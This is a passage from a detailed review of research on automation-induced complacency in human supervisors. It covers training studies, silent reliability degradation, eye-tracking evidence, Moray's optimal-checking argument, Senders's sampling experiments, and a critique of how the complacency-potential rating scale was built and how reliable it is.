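People had ten minutes of practice before the 1993 experiment, which may be too little to build a habit of checking. In the 2009 experiment, Singh and colleagues trained half the participants with the automation for 30 minutes and half for 60, and both groups went on to detect about 49% of failures. Singh and colleagues also describe two earlier studies of manual training. In a 1999 thesis, Sharma found that longer training improved performance in general but did not reduce complacency. In 2000, Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman compared 30 and 60 minutes of manual training and also found no benefit.

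The three null results agree, but an extra half hour is not much. Individual scores in the 2009 experiment also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 36 percentage points, which could have hidden a benefit of a few points.

Practice with automation that works may not help people notice failures, because it mainly teaches them that the automation works. Bailey and Scerbo's 2007 experiments suggested that long experience with a highly reliable system can severely impair a person's ability to notice unexpected states. If so, more practice could even do harm unless it includes failures. Training that includes failures is a separate method and has had better results.

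Professional experience does not seem to remove the problem. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* covered tests of pilots and air traffic controllers as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. In one of those tests, published in 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The aid helped the controllers while it worked, but when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect it than when they worked without an aid. Their eye movements suggested that they had looked at the radar less.

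Such tests do not show that experts miss as many failures as students, because a controller may catch fewer failures with an aid than without one and still catch many more than a novice. The tests also provide little evidence about expertise in a particular piece of equipment, since a controller with 20 years' experience of traffic may know almost nothing about how a new aid fails.

### After the first failure

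The first-failure effect is a tendency to respond worse to the first failure of trusted automation than to later ones. The first failure contradicts everything the person has seen the system do, but by the second, they know it can go wrong. If the effect is large, experiments that average performance over 20 or 70 failures overstate how well people would respond in a cockpit, where the first failure may be the only one.

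Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment gives the idea limited support. Students with the computer aid were clearly slower than unaided students only on the first event the aid missed, but the difference may have disappeared afterward because the unaided group grew tired.

The results with frequent failures fit less well with the idea that one failure is enough to make people alert. If it were, the constant-reliability group in 1993 should have improved early and stayed better, but its detection rate remained low for 100 minutes. In the 2009 experiment, any improvement after the early failures was short-lived. People caught 48% of failures in the first ten minutes of a session, 55% in the next ten and 44% in the last ten, and overall they did slightly worse in the second session than in the first.

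In an experiment by Lee and Moray, described by Singh and colleagues, people running a simulated industrial process reported much less trust in the automation after a fault. Their trust took several trials to recover, but they quickly went back to using the automation.

Another reason is that people can't learn from a failure they don't notice. In the near-perfect automation experiment, trust fell only among people who detected the failures. The 1993 program gave no sign of a miss, so a participant could miss a dozen failures without knowing that any had occurred. The effect may therefore be much weaker when nothing signals a failure than when the failure is impossible to overlook, which would account for much of the mixed evidence. An experiment could test this directly by announcing the first failure to half the participants and hiding it from the rest.

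### Slow and silent failures

In all these experiments, the automation either caught an event or missed it. Real systems can also deteriorate gradually. For example, an inspection system that used to be right nine times in ten might become slightly less accurate because a camera lens gets dirty or the factory changes its materials. No single mistake reveals the change, because the system always made some.

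Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, they first got used to an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without notice. Participants checked the aid's individual verdicts and pressed a "Failure" button if they judged that the aid had become worse.

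Tan and colleagues fitted curves relating the size of the drop to the chance of a report. The table gives the chance, calculated from those curves, that a typical participant would have pressed the button by the end of the 100 screens.

| Drop in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

By that point, people had an even chance of reporting a failure if an aid that started at 75% had dropped by about 2.5 points, or if one that started at 90% had dropped by 4.6 points. This looks like the older pattern, in which a good record made people slower to suspect a failure. But people with the weaker aid also reported a failure in nearly a third of the scenarios where nothing had changed, and people with the better aid were better at telling a real decline from no decline. Their good first impression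 seems to have made them more reluctant to report a failure, but no less able to recognise a large one.

Chance, rather than complacency, explains some of the difficulty of noticing that an aid has become less accurate. When accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, the expected number of mistakes in 100 screens rises from 10 to 15, but chance alone commonly moves that number by about three in either direction. Even someone who counted every mistake could not be sure that the aid had changed. After 20 screens, the expected difference is only one mistake. The estimated drop needed to give participants an even chance of reporting a change at that stage was more than 15 percentage points in both conditions, larger than any drop in the experiment.

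In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had people supervise automated steering around a simulated bend. During each 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error without warning and the car began to drift. The errors ranged from negligible to large enough to require rapid action. Drivers responded later and less predictably to the milder errors. Listening for target letters in a stream of speech also affected their responses.

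Drivers can reasonably respond later to a gentle drift because they have more time. Mole and colleagues therefore measured both how quickly drivers reacted and how much time remained before the car would have left its lane. Their model, based on these responses, predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. Drivers in the study faced a steering error on every trial and knew they were responsible for taking over, so a driver whose car has steered well for months may do worse.

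Silent failures, which produce no visible error, can also get past people who are actively checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault. This differs from the usual picture of complacency, in which the supervisor fails to look.

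## Where attention goes, and whether looking away is an error

Someone who misses an automation failure may have been looking elsewhere, or may have looked at the display without taking it in. Both count as the same miss in the detection rate. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained complacency mainly by where attention goes. When tasks compete, people shift attention from the automated task to the manual ones. In the simulated cockpit, the tracking circle drifts as soon as they neglect it, whereas the gauges usually need no action.

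This would explain why people with only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure in 1993. It also predicts that people who miss a failure have been looking at the automated display less, a prediction that key presses cannot test.

### Eye movements

Metzger and Parasuraman's *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005) reports that air traffic controllers who missed a conflict while using an imperfect aid had looked at the radar less, as the attentional account predicts. But the evidence concerns a single conflict, and the experimenters did not control where participants looked, so tiredness, for example, might have made some controllers both look at the radar less and take longer to understand what it showed.

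In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded the eye movements of 39 student pilots under four conditions. The pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, searched the ground for camouflaged objects and watched a set of gauges for system failures, each of which lasted 30 seconds. One group watched the gauges unaided, and a second had a sound alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were right 60% of the time, with mostly false alarms in one group and mostly misses in the other. The experimenters told the pilots which kind of alert they had but not how often it would be wrong.

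| Alert | Share of looking time on the gauges, quiet periods | Failures detected, busy periods | Delay before looking at the gauges, busy periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 92% | 19 s |
| Always right | 5.7% | 100% | 4.5 s |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 42% | 16 s |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 58% | 4.0 s |

The delay starts at the alert, or at the failure itself in the group without alerts. Wickens and colleagues interpreted the results using Joachim Meyer's distinction between reliance, which is how far a person depends on the alert while it is silent, and compliance, which is how readily the person responds when it sounds. Pilots with the perfect alert showed both. They spent less than half as much time looking at the gauges as unaided pilots, and they looked quickly when the alert sounded. False alarms mainly reduced compliance. Pilots who had heard too many took almost as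 long to look as pilots with no alert.

Misses made pilots rely less on the alert, and those whose alert tended to miss failures watched the gauges more than unaided pilots did. The extra looking helped them little. In busy periods they caught only 58% of failures, and they also seemed to find fewer of the objects on the ground, although that difference was only marginally significant. Every group caught every failure in quiet periods, so the pilots may have stopped the extra looking when they became busy. With about ten pilots in each group, the sizes of all these effects are uncertain.

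Still, these pilots do not seem negligent. They looked away from gauges that the alert would cover and watched more closely when it might not. They knew more about their automation than the participants in the 1993 experiment, who knew that theirs was imperfect but had to discover how it behaved.

### Looking without noticing

If people miss failures only because they are looking elsewhere, putting the automated display where they already look should solve the problem. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman placed the gauges centrally, but participants still had to move their eyes between the gauges and the other tasks. In 1997 Duley and colleagues placed the gauges on the tracking display itself, so that anyone steering the circle had them in view, but people still missed automation failures.

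Crowding two tasks into one window may have made the pointers somewhat harder to read. But psychologists know from other work that people absorbed in one task can miss an obvious event right where they are looking. On this reading, the participants' eyes stayed on the automated task, but they attended to the circle and ignored the pointers around it.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found something similar in a task where an automated aid diagnosed faults in a simulated process. Some people followed a wrong diagnosis without opening all the information they needed to check it. Others opened the information that contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway. They may have seen the contradiction and discounted it, or read the values without thinking about what they meant.

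Eye tracking can therefore make a supervisor appear more attentive than they are. Never looking at a display is good evidence that someone isn't paying attention to it, but looking at it is much weaker evidence that they are.

Attention can also leave the screen. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) examined mind wandering, the drift of thought away from the task, in people supervising automation. It found that mind wandering affected how engaged people were but did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Mind wandering could help explain why more than half of Molloy and Parasuraman's students missed the single event when a simple visual task was all they had to do. But if people's minds wander just as much with unreliable automation, mind wandering is less useful for explaining why they miss more failures when the automation is more reliable.

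### Is trust the cause?

A common explanation for missed failures is that people come to trust automation that works well, and so look at it less. It is plausible that good performance builds trust and that looking less leads people to miss failures, but the evidence that trust governs how much people look is weak.

Some studies find that trust and monitoring are related. In two studies from *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), people flew by hand while monitoring an automated system, and those who trusted the system more tended to monitor it less well. In a driving study, *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* (2021), the low-trust group scanned the areas relevant to driving more often, while the high-trust group watched videos for longer and reported less workload.

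Such an association could arise in several ways. Sibley and colleagues found that trust rose among people who had missed a failure, so poor checking can cause high trust as well as result from it. Griffiths and colleagues even found that students resolved more of the conflicts the automation missed after their trust had risen above its usual level. Someone with two manual tasks may also distrust the automation but have no time to check it.

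How researchers measure trust also limits some of the eye-movement evidence. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of methods, describes researchers who use gaze to measure trust, treating a person who looks at the automation more often as trusting it less. An experimenter who infers trust this way cannot use the same data to show that trust reduces looking, though the measure may be sensible in a study of something else. A more convincing test would change people's trust while keeping the automation and workload the same, then measure gaze and missed failures separately.

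### Why a missed failure does not prove complacency

If the attentional account is correct and people do look away from automation that usually works, they may be right to do so. Neville Moray, a psychologist who had spent much of his career on how people monitor instruments, made this objection with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and developed it in a paper of his own in 2003.

1. A person can look closely at only one thing at a time. Each look at the gauges is time taken from the tracking circle or the fuel tanks.
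2. A malfunction that lasts only a few seconds can therefore begin and end while the person is properly occupied with something else. Even someone who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some failures.
3. The best division depends on how often each display has something important to show and how much it would cost to miss it. An automated task that seldom fails deserves fewer looks than one that fails often, unless its failures are much more serious.
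4. A missed failure is thus compatible with too little checking, the right amount, or even too much.
5. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked, measure how often the person did look, and compare the two.

Moray called a supervisor who checks less often than the optimal rate complacent, one who checks more often sceptical, and one who checks at the optimal rate "eutactic". A sceptical supervisor may catch more failures than a eutactic one while doing the whole job worse.

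In the drone experiment, the pilots with a perfect alert looked at the gauges much less than anyone else, but the alert covered every failure, so looking more would not have helped them. If the alert had failed once without warning, most of them would probably have been slow to notice, and an investigator might well have called them complacent.

Moray and Inagaki also thought the word unfair. They wrote that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes the passage in its article *Complacency*.

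The objection applies to the 1993 experiment, whose detection rates of 33% and 82% do not show which group was closer to the right amount of checking.

By 2019, researchers generally took complacency to involve monitoring that is "suboptimal or below a normative rate" and that leads to failures in performance, according to Merritt and colleagues in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. But Merritt and colleagues also noted that researchers often measure complacency only by failed or slow detection, without comparing monitoring to a normative rate.

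### Senders's dials and the sampling theorem

To find the optimal checking rate, Moray could draw on research that John Senders began in the 1950s and 1960s. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes the experiments. In the first, which Senders published in 1964, five students each watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days, and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The pointers moved at random, some faster than others. A camera filmed the students' eyes, and Senders analysed three minutes of film from each hour.

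He expected the looks to follow the sampling theorem from communications engineering. If a signal has a bandwidth of W, meaning that its fastest component goes through W cycles a second, an engineer can reconstruct the whole signal from evenly spaced readings taken at least 2W times a second. With fewer readings, a fast wave can look like a slow one. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.32 cycles a second would need 0.64 looks a second, or roughly one every 1.6 seconds.

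The students came remarkably close. The number of looks a second at each dial followed the line

looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44W

with a correlation of 0.98. The slope is somewhat steeper than the theoretical 2, so they looked at the fast dials a little more than necessary.

Senders's later experiments, with five high school students and six dials, fitted the theorem less well. The relationship was again nearly a straight line, but this time it was

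looks per second = 0.18 + 0.61W.

At the slowest dial, with a bandwidth of 0.03, this gives about 0.2 looks a second, more than three times what the theorem requires. At the fastest, with a bandwidth of 0.48, it gives 0.47, about half the requirement. Senders suspected that the students forgot where the slow pointers were and kept returning to them. Or they may have been able to see a pointer's speed as well as its position. An observer who can read both needs only W looks a second, but reading speed cannot explain why the slopes for four dials and six dials differed so much.

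Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second. Their results closely resembled the original ones. They could also match each look to the pointer's position at that moment, which Senders could not do with film. People looked at irregular intervals, and the chance of a look depended on the pointer's angle and speed, so what people could see of the pointers helped determine where they looked next. Their looking rates were closer to the theoretical rates when the fast dials were in the middle of the display, where reaching them took less eye movement.

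People may notice that a dial needs attention before they look directly at it. In *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), Eisma, Bakay and de Winter used a window that moved with the viewer's gaze and hid the rest of the display. Without peripheral vision, people distributed their looks among the dials much less effectively. What seemed to be a learned sense of each dial's bandwidth may partly have been a response to fast movement in peripheral vision.

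These experiments show that people divide their looks systematically in response to how much each instrument moves, but they do not provide the standard that Moray's argument depends on. The sampling theorem gives the number of looks required to reconstruct a pointer's entire path, but a supervisor needs to know only whether something has gone wrong. The theorem leaves out how serious it would be to miss a problem, so it gives the same number of looks for a fuel gauge and a cabin thermometer that move at the same speed. It also does not account for automation. A pointer moves just as fast when a computer is monitoring it, so the theorem gives the same number of looks with a perfect machine as with none.

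A model by Jaime Carbonell, which Eisma and colleagues also describe, comes closer. Looking at one instrument delays looking at the others, and the risk from an instrument grows the longer it goes unchecked. Carbonell calculated that risk from the probability that the instrument would pass its limit and how serious that would be. The best policy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk. Carbonell and colleagues tested the model with some success, but later researchers made little use of it.

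### How much checking would pay

A simple calculation with figures from the 1993 experiment illustrates how much the answer depends on what a person loses by watching or by looking away. Nobody has tested whether it describes how people behave. The experiment had 1.6 malfunctions a minute, each visible for ten seconds. At the high level of reliability, the automation caught 87.5% of them, leaving the person one every five minutes.

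To be sure of catching every failure, the person has to look at the gauges at least once every ten seconds. That makes six looks a minute, or 30 looks for each failure caught. This constant checking pays only if missing a failure costs more than 30 looks, where the cost of a look is whatever harm it does to tracking and fuel management. In general, if λ is the number of malfunctions a minute, r the share that the machine catches and T the time in minutes for which each is visible, checking pays when

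cost of a miss ÷ cost of a look > 1 / [λ(1 − r)T].

| Caught by the machine | Failures left to the person | Looks needed per failure caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 a minute | 3.75 |
| 56.25% | 0.7 a minute | 8.6 |
| 87.5% | 0.2 a minute | 30 |
| 99% | one every 62.5 minutes | 375 |

Someone who looks every 20 seconds instead of every ten makes half as many looks and catches half as many failures, so catching each failure still takes 30 looks. Under these assumptions, a person should either check every ten seconds or not check at all.

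People rarely look at such regular intervals, however. If they look at random moments, some looks fall close together and some gaps last longer than ten seconds. With n looks a minute, the chance that at least one falls within a given ten-second malfunction is 1 − e^(−n/6). Each extra look raises this chance by less than the one before, so the best rate lies between never looking and looking constantly. Suppose missing a malfunction is as bad as having to make K extra looks, where K is more than 30. At the best rate for the high-reliability automation, the person still misses 30/K of the malfunctions.

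If one miss counts as much as 45 looks, the best rate is about one look every 25 seconds, and the person catches 33% of failures. Parasuraman and colleagues regarded that detection rate as evidence of complacency. If a miss counts as much as 167 looks, the best rate is about one look every six seconds, and the person catches 82%. Either figure can therefore come from someone who is checking exactly as much as he or she should, which illustrates Moray's point.

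By the same calculation, if a miss is as bad as 45 looks, the less reliable automation would justify enough checking to catch 81% of failures. But in the 1993 experiment, people with low constant reliability did not do significantly better than those with high constant reliability. No single weight on a miss would make catching 33% of failures the best result for both groups. At least some of the constant-reliability participants were therefore probably checking at the wrong rate, unless the experiment was too small to reveal a real difference between the groups.

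All this assumes that malfunctions arrive at random, that one look is enough to recognise any malfunction on the four gauges, that every look disrupts tracking equally and that the person knows how reliable the automation is. The pointers wobbled even in normal operation, so a brief glance might have been ambiguous, which would make checking less worthwhile. But checking is more worthwhile when the tracking circle is steady, because a glance at the gauges then barely disrupts tracking. It is also more worthwhile because nobody told the participants how often the automation would fail, so they could use each look to learn how reliable it was as well as to detect a fault.

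Even when automation catches 99% of malfunctions, a ratio of 375 to 1 does not excuse the supervisor from checking, because a crash is far worse than the effort of 375 glances at an altimeter. The crew of Flight 401 could have spared the attention to look. The harder problem in a cockpit is fitting checks of many systems, each with a tiny chance of failing, among tasks that need immediate attention.

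Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built a more specific model of a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and looked for the lowest. The best strategy was the same whatever the reliability of the automation, which seems to contradict the idea that better machines need less checking. The simple calculation above has a similar feature. Reliability affects whether regular checking is worthwhile at all, but once it is, the best interval is ten seconds, because that is how long a malfunction lasts.

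When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people using constant, highly reliable automation had put more effort into monitoring than the ideal, but became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with complacency as the cause of the participants' poor performance.

The shortfall from the ideal is the kind of evidence that Moray asked for, and it supports complacency. But the improvement is evidence against a version of complacency in which people grow careless as the machine proves reliable. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people start out checking too little and correct this only slowly, and practice on the manual tasks could also have freed some attention for the gauges. The verdict also depends on how much weight the experimenter gives to outcomes such as missed malfunctions, because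 different weights would produce a different ideal.

### Checking what people checked

An optimal rate is easier to calculate when a person has a definite question to answer. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave participants such a question in a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. Participants could open system readings to check the diagnosis, and the computer recorded which ones they opened.

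For each diagnosis, the experimenters knew which readings a person would need to verify it. They compared these with the readings the participant opened before accepting the aid's advice. Someone who opened only some of the necessary readings had checked too little, even if the diagnosis was correct. Because the measure does not require a missed failure, it can detect poor checking during the long periods when the automation works, which is when complacency should develop.

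Participants often did not fully check the aid's diagnoses. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it had tended to check less than the others. Incomplete checking made this error more likely but not inevitable, since many people who had also checked too little did not follow the wrong diagnosis. The measure of checking also changed for participants who had seen the aid fail in training.

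This answers much of the objection. Bahner and colleagues had a standard, observed the behaviour directly and could compare the two without using the outcome as evidence. Their standard is stricter than Moray's, however. It specifies what a person needs to open to verify a diagnosis completely, but not whether complete verification is worth the time for every diagnosis. It probably is where a wrong repair could kill a crew. For an aid that suggests routine repairs and is almost always right, an employer might prefer spot checks. The measure can also miss people who open a reading but do not think about it.

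It also suits diagnosis better than prolonged monitoring. The need for a diagnosis arises at a definite moment, and a limited number of readings bear on it. A person watching four gauges for two hours has no such list, so the right rate of looking has to come from a model of costs.

### Is complacency a folk model?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel wanted to abandon the concept of automation-induced complacency rather than measure it better. It was their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion about the mind that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence can refute it, and that people readily extend it to situations it wasn't designed for. They proposed that researchers concentrate on how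 people perform and spend less effort inferring uncertain states of mind.

The first charge is a fair criticism of the circular explanations in many accident reports. Dekker's later essay *The danger of losing situation awareness* makes a similar complaint about Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, which connects complacency with biased attention and a loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening). Dekker cites an earlier warning by John Flach and argues that such models are circular. If the only evidence that a pilot lost awareness is that the pilot missed something, the lost awareness cannot explain the miss.

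Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts supported by many experiments. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and can represent them in computer models. They also argued that these concepts differ from performance itself. Two controllers may catch the same conflicts while one has attention to spare and the other is close to the limit. A researcher who recorded only performance would miss this difference, which will matter when traffic increases.

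The eye-movement work gives defenders of the complacency concept a good case against the charge that it merely relabels carelessness. The account in which people shift attention to manual tasks under load has parts that researchers can measure separately, including workload, gaze and detection, and it is precise enough to simulate. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model in which behaviour emerges from a network of simple linked units. The model accounted for the basic complacency effect, the effects of variable reliability and task complexity, and the benefit of periodically returning control to the person. It may still be wrong about how people produce these results, even though it fits them.

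The charge that nothing could refute the concept is harder to settle. Thackray and Touchstone's experiment could have counted as a refutation, but Parasuraman and colleagues instead added the condition that people must have other work to do. A researcher could protect almost any idea that way, but this condition led to a new prediction, that people would miss failures with three tasks but not with one, which could easily have been wrong. Duley and colleagues' result could also make the attentional version harder to refute. If people can be complacent whether or not they are looking at the gauges, gaze alone can no longer refute the idea, and its defenders need another way to show where attention was.

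Dekker and Hollnagel were right that people overextend the word "complacency". Aerossurance describes a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and incidents since 2005 involving people working on railway tracks. The most common factor, present in 75% of them, was "complacency and over familiarity". In one near miss close to Doncaster in May 2015, a team had walked back from its worksite without arranging to stop the trains and had come to no harm. After lunch they did it again. The whole team agreed that complacency had played a part, but nobody was supervising a machine, so experiments with automated gauges do little to explain what happened.

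In 2012 Gemma Innes-Jones, a human-factors specialist whose work the same article discusses, proposed breaking the label into parts by asking whether the person had failed to perceive a risk or had perceived it and accepted it. The same distinction applies to the gauges. A participant who thinks the automation never fails has misjudged the risk. One who knows that it fails every few minutes, and still decides that the fuel matters more, has made a choice about priorities that may be correct. The two could have identical detection rates, and their eye movements might not differ either. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to find out what each believed about the machine, and such beliefs are among the states of mind that Dekker and Hollnagel hoped to do without.

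## How the complacency-potential rating scale was built and what it measures

The complacency-potential rating scale (CPRS) is a questionnaire meant to record people's beliefs about automation. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) presented it in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"* as a measure of complacency potential, which they thought could stay harmless for a long time. For example, a pilot may skip items on a take-off checklist for years without harm and come to think they hardly matter. The habit does damage only when a skipped item is at fault and there is another problem, such as heavy workload.

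The paper that introduced the scale reprinted a report from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to show the kind of attitude the scale was meant to measure. A crew was told to descend from 37,000 feet and cross a certain point at 24,000, and programmed this into the flight management computer. The captain then entered a new cruising speed and altitude, which deleted the instruction. The two pilots had different pages of the computer open, and neither showed the deletion. The aircraft slowed its descent and crossed the point 1,000 feet too high. The captain blamed the crew's confidence that the aircraft would obey any restriction they had programmed into it.

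That confidence was reasonable until the captain changed the entry. Many of the beliefs that a complacency questionnaire has to cover are also usually true, and holding them is part of knowing the equipment.

### Choosing and scoring the statements

Singh and colleagues began with 100 general statements about the benefits and drawbacks of automation, based on ideas from ASRS reports, existing questionnaires on attitudes to computers, and conversations with engineers and psychologists. Four readers who knew the ASRS reports on complacency then chose 20 statements for their face validity, meaning they appeared to measure the right thing. Sixteen counted towards the score, and the other four were fillers meant to show whether people were answering conscientiously.

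After a trial with ten volunteers, 139 undergraduates at the Catholic University of America (50 men and 89 women, average age 20) filled in the questionnaire for course credit. The researchers analysed the answers to decide whether to drop any statements, and kept them all. Nearly all the selection was therefore based on the judgement of four readers. The students never saw the other 80 statements, so nobody can tell whether some of those would have worked better.

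People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). If a statement favours automation, the rating is the score. If it is against automation, the scorer subtracts the rating from 6. One such statement is that searching a library's card catalogue by hand is more reliable than searching by computer. A student who strongly disagrees answers 1 but scores 5, because disagreeing favours the computer.

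The 16 scores add up to a total between 16 (low complacency potential) and 80 (high). The students' totals ranged from 40 to 75, with a mean of 57.69 and a standard deviation of 6.09. Someone who was neutral on every statement would score 48, so the average student, at about 3.6 points per statement, was mildly in favour of automation.

The scale has no set score above which a person counts as prone to complacency, so researchers who want two groups have to divide their own sample. According to Gawron, Prinzel and colleagues did this in 2001 by classing people who scored above the median as high in complacency and those below it as low. A Catholic University student with a total of 55 would probably have landed in the low group despite liking automation more than not. Anyone comparing studies also has to check whether higher numbers mean agreement or disagreement, since Gawron describes the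 2001 version as using 1 for "strongly agree".

Reversed statements are included partly to offset the common habit of agreeing with any statement in a questionnaire. Singh and colleagues wrote that they had included parallel positive and negative statements, but of the 12 in their table, ten favour automation and only two oppose it. The two further examples in their text also favour it, and the remaining two scored statements are unknown.

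A person who answers "agree" to all 16 statements without reading them would score 48 on a balanced questionnaire, but between 56 and 60 on the CPRS, depending on the wording of the two unknown statements. The students' average was 57.69. Most of them were presumably reading the statements, but it is impossible to tell from the total whether a student is mildly enthusiastic about automation or just tends to agree.

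### Sorting the answers into factors

Singh and colleagues then asked whether the 16 statements measured one attitude or several. They used factor analysis, which uses the correlations between every pair of statements to find groups of statements that people tend to agree with together. Each group is treated as a sign of a shared underlying attitude, called a factor. A statement's loading is its correlation with the factor. They counted a statement as belonging to a factor if its loading was at least 0.3. This is a lenient rule, because at a loading of 0.3 the factor accounts for only 9% of the variation in people's answers to that statement.

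Each factor also has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation in all the answers it accounts for. Each of the 16 statements contributes one unit of variation, for a total of 16. A factor with an eigenvalue of 3.05 therefore accounts for about as much variation as three statements contribute, or 19.1% of the total. Singh and colleagues kept the five factors with eigenvalues above 1, which together accounted for 53.2% of the variation. The statements in the table are shortened.

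| Factor | Statements | Eigenvalue | Share of variation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General automation | 4 | 3.05 | 19.1% | I often use automated devices |
| Confidence | 4 | 1.76 | 11.0% | Automatic landing systems have made flying safer |
| Reliance | 3 | 1.44 | 9.0% | Cash machines help protect accounts from dishonest people |
| Trust | 3 | 1.21 | 7.6% | Computerised transfers have made banking safer |
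| Safety | 2 | 1.05 | 6.5% | I feel safer paying in money at a cash machine than with a teller |

The scale's developers treated the general factor as an attitude to automation itself and proposed the other four factors as components of complacency. The total score includes all five, so it does not separate complacency from a general liking for automation.

The researchers chose the factors' names after seeing which statements went together, and the names fit loosely. Three of the five examples in the table mention safety, but only one belongs to the safety factor. The other statement in that factor is about setting a video recorder to tape a television programme for a class. Three of the four confidence statements concern medicine, so that factor may reflect students' opinions of hospital technology more than their confidence in machines in general.

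Three of the names also match the parts of a model Riley proposed in 1989, in which trust, reliance and confidence shape how pilots use automation. Singh and colleagues saw their results as relevant to that model, but "confidence" seems to mean different things in the two. On the CPRS, it means confidence in the machine. In Riley's model, a pilot whose confidence exceeds their trust switches to manual control, so it must mean confidence in flying without the automation.

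Singh and colleagues described the five factors as independent, but their method would have produced independent factors whatever the students had answered. After finding the factors, they applied varimax rotation, which adjusts the factors so that each statement belongs as clearly as possible to one of them, while keeping the factors uncorrelated.

The sample was also small for this kind of analysis, with fewer than nine people per statement. Costello and Osborne found in 2005 that factor analyses with five people per item recovered the correct structure only 40% of the time, and those with ten did so 60% of the time. Researchers ran a larger test while developing the 2019 scale, a ten-item successor to the CPRS. They gave 475 online workers the 12 CPRS statements from the 1993 table because they could not obtain the rest. Neither the four complacency factors nor a single overall factor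 fitted the answers well.

In that sample, scores on the reliance and trust statements correlated at 0.48. If anything, the statements in each set had slightly less in common with one another than with those in the other set, so there is little reason to treat reliance and trust on this questionnaire as separate attitudes. Many researchers have added up all the answers, which avoids having to divide them into factors but assumes that a single total is meaningful.

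### Reliability figures that cannot all be right

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives much the same result when nothing about the person has changed. Singh and colleagues estimated the scale's reliability in two ways. In a retest, 44 of the original students posted back a second copy after three months, and their two scores correlated at 0.87. The researchers also estimated internal consistency, or how consistently the items measure one thing, using Cronbach's alpha, which normally ranges from 0 to 1. They reported an alpha of 0.90 for the whole scale and between 0.82 and 0.97 for the five factors.

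These alphas are very high for such a mixed set of statements. They are also incompatible with the eigenvalues in the same paper. The following check is an original calculation from the published figures.

Alpha compares the variance of people's totals with the variances of the separate statements:

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the statement variances) / (variance of the total)]

where k is the number of statements. If the statements have nothing to do with one another, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is zero. If people who score high on one statement also score high on the others, the totals spread out much further, and alpha approaches 1.

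The largest eigenvalue, E, limits how far the totals can spread. However the statements combine, the variance of the total can be at most E times the sum of their separate variances. The fraction in the formula therefore cannot fall below 1/E, which gives alpha a ceiling:

α ≤ [k / (k − 1)] × (1 − 1/E)

A scale with 16 statements and a largest eigenvalue of 3.05 can have an alpha of at most 16/15 × (1 − 1/3.05), or about 0.72. An alpha of 0.90 would need a largest eigenvalue of at least 6.4, meaning a single factor would account for at least 40% of the variation instead of 19.1%.

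The same formula applies to each factor's own statements. If the four general statements have an alpha of 0.97, their largest eigenvalue must be at least 3.67. Adding the other 12 statements cannot lower it, so the largest eigenvalue for all 16 should also be at least 3.67, but Singh and colleagues reported 3.05.

The table sets out what each of the 1993 alphas would require, next to the alphas from the 475 online workers.

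| Statements | Number in 1993 | Alpha in 1993 | Smallest eigenvalue that allows it | Alpha among online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General automation | 4 | 0.97 | 3.67 | not tested |
| Confidence | 4 | 0.82 | 2.60 | 0.71 |
| Reliance | 3 | 0.85 | 2.31 | 0.39 |
| Trust | 3 | 0.89 | 2.46 | 0.38 |
| Safety | 2 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| Whole scale | 16 | 0.90 | 6.40 | 0.74 (12 statements) |

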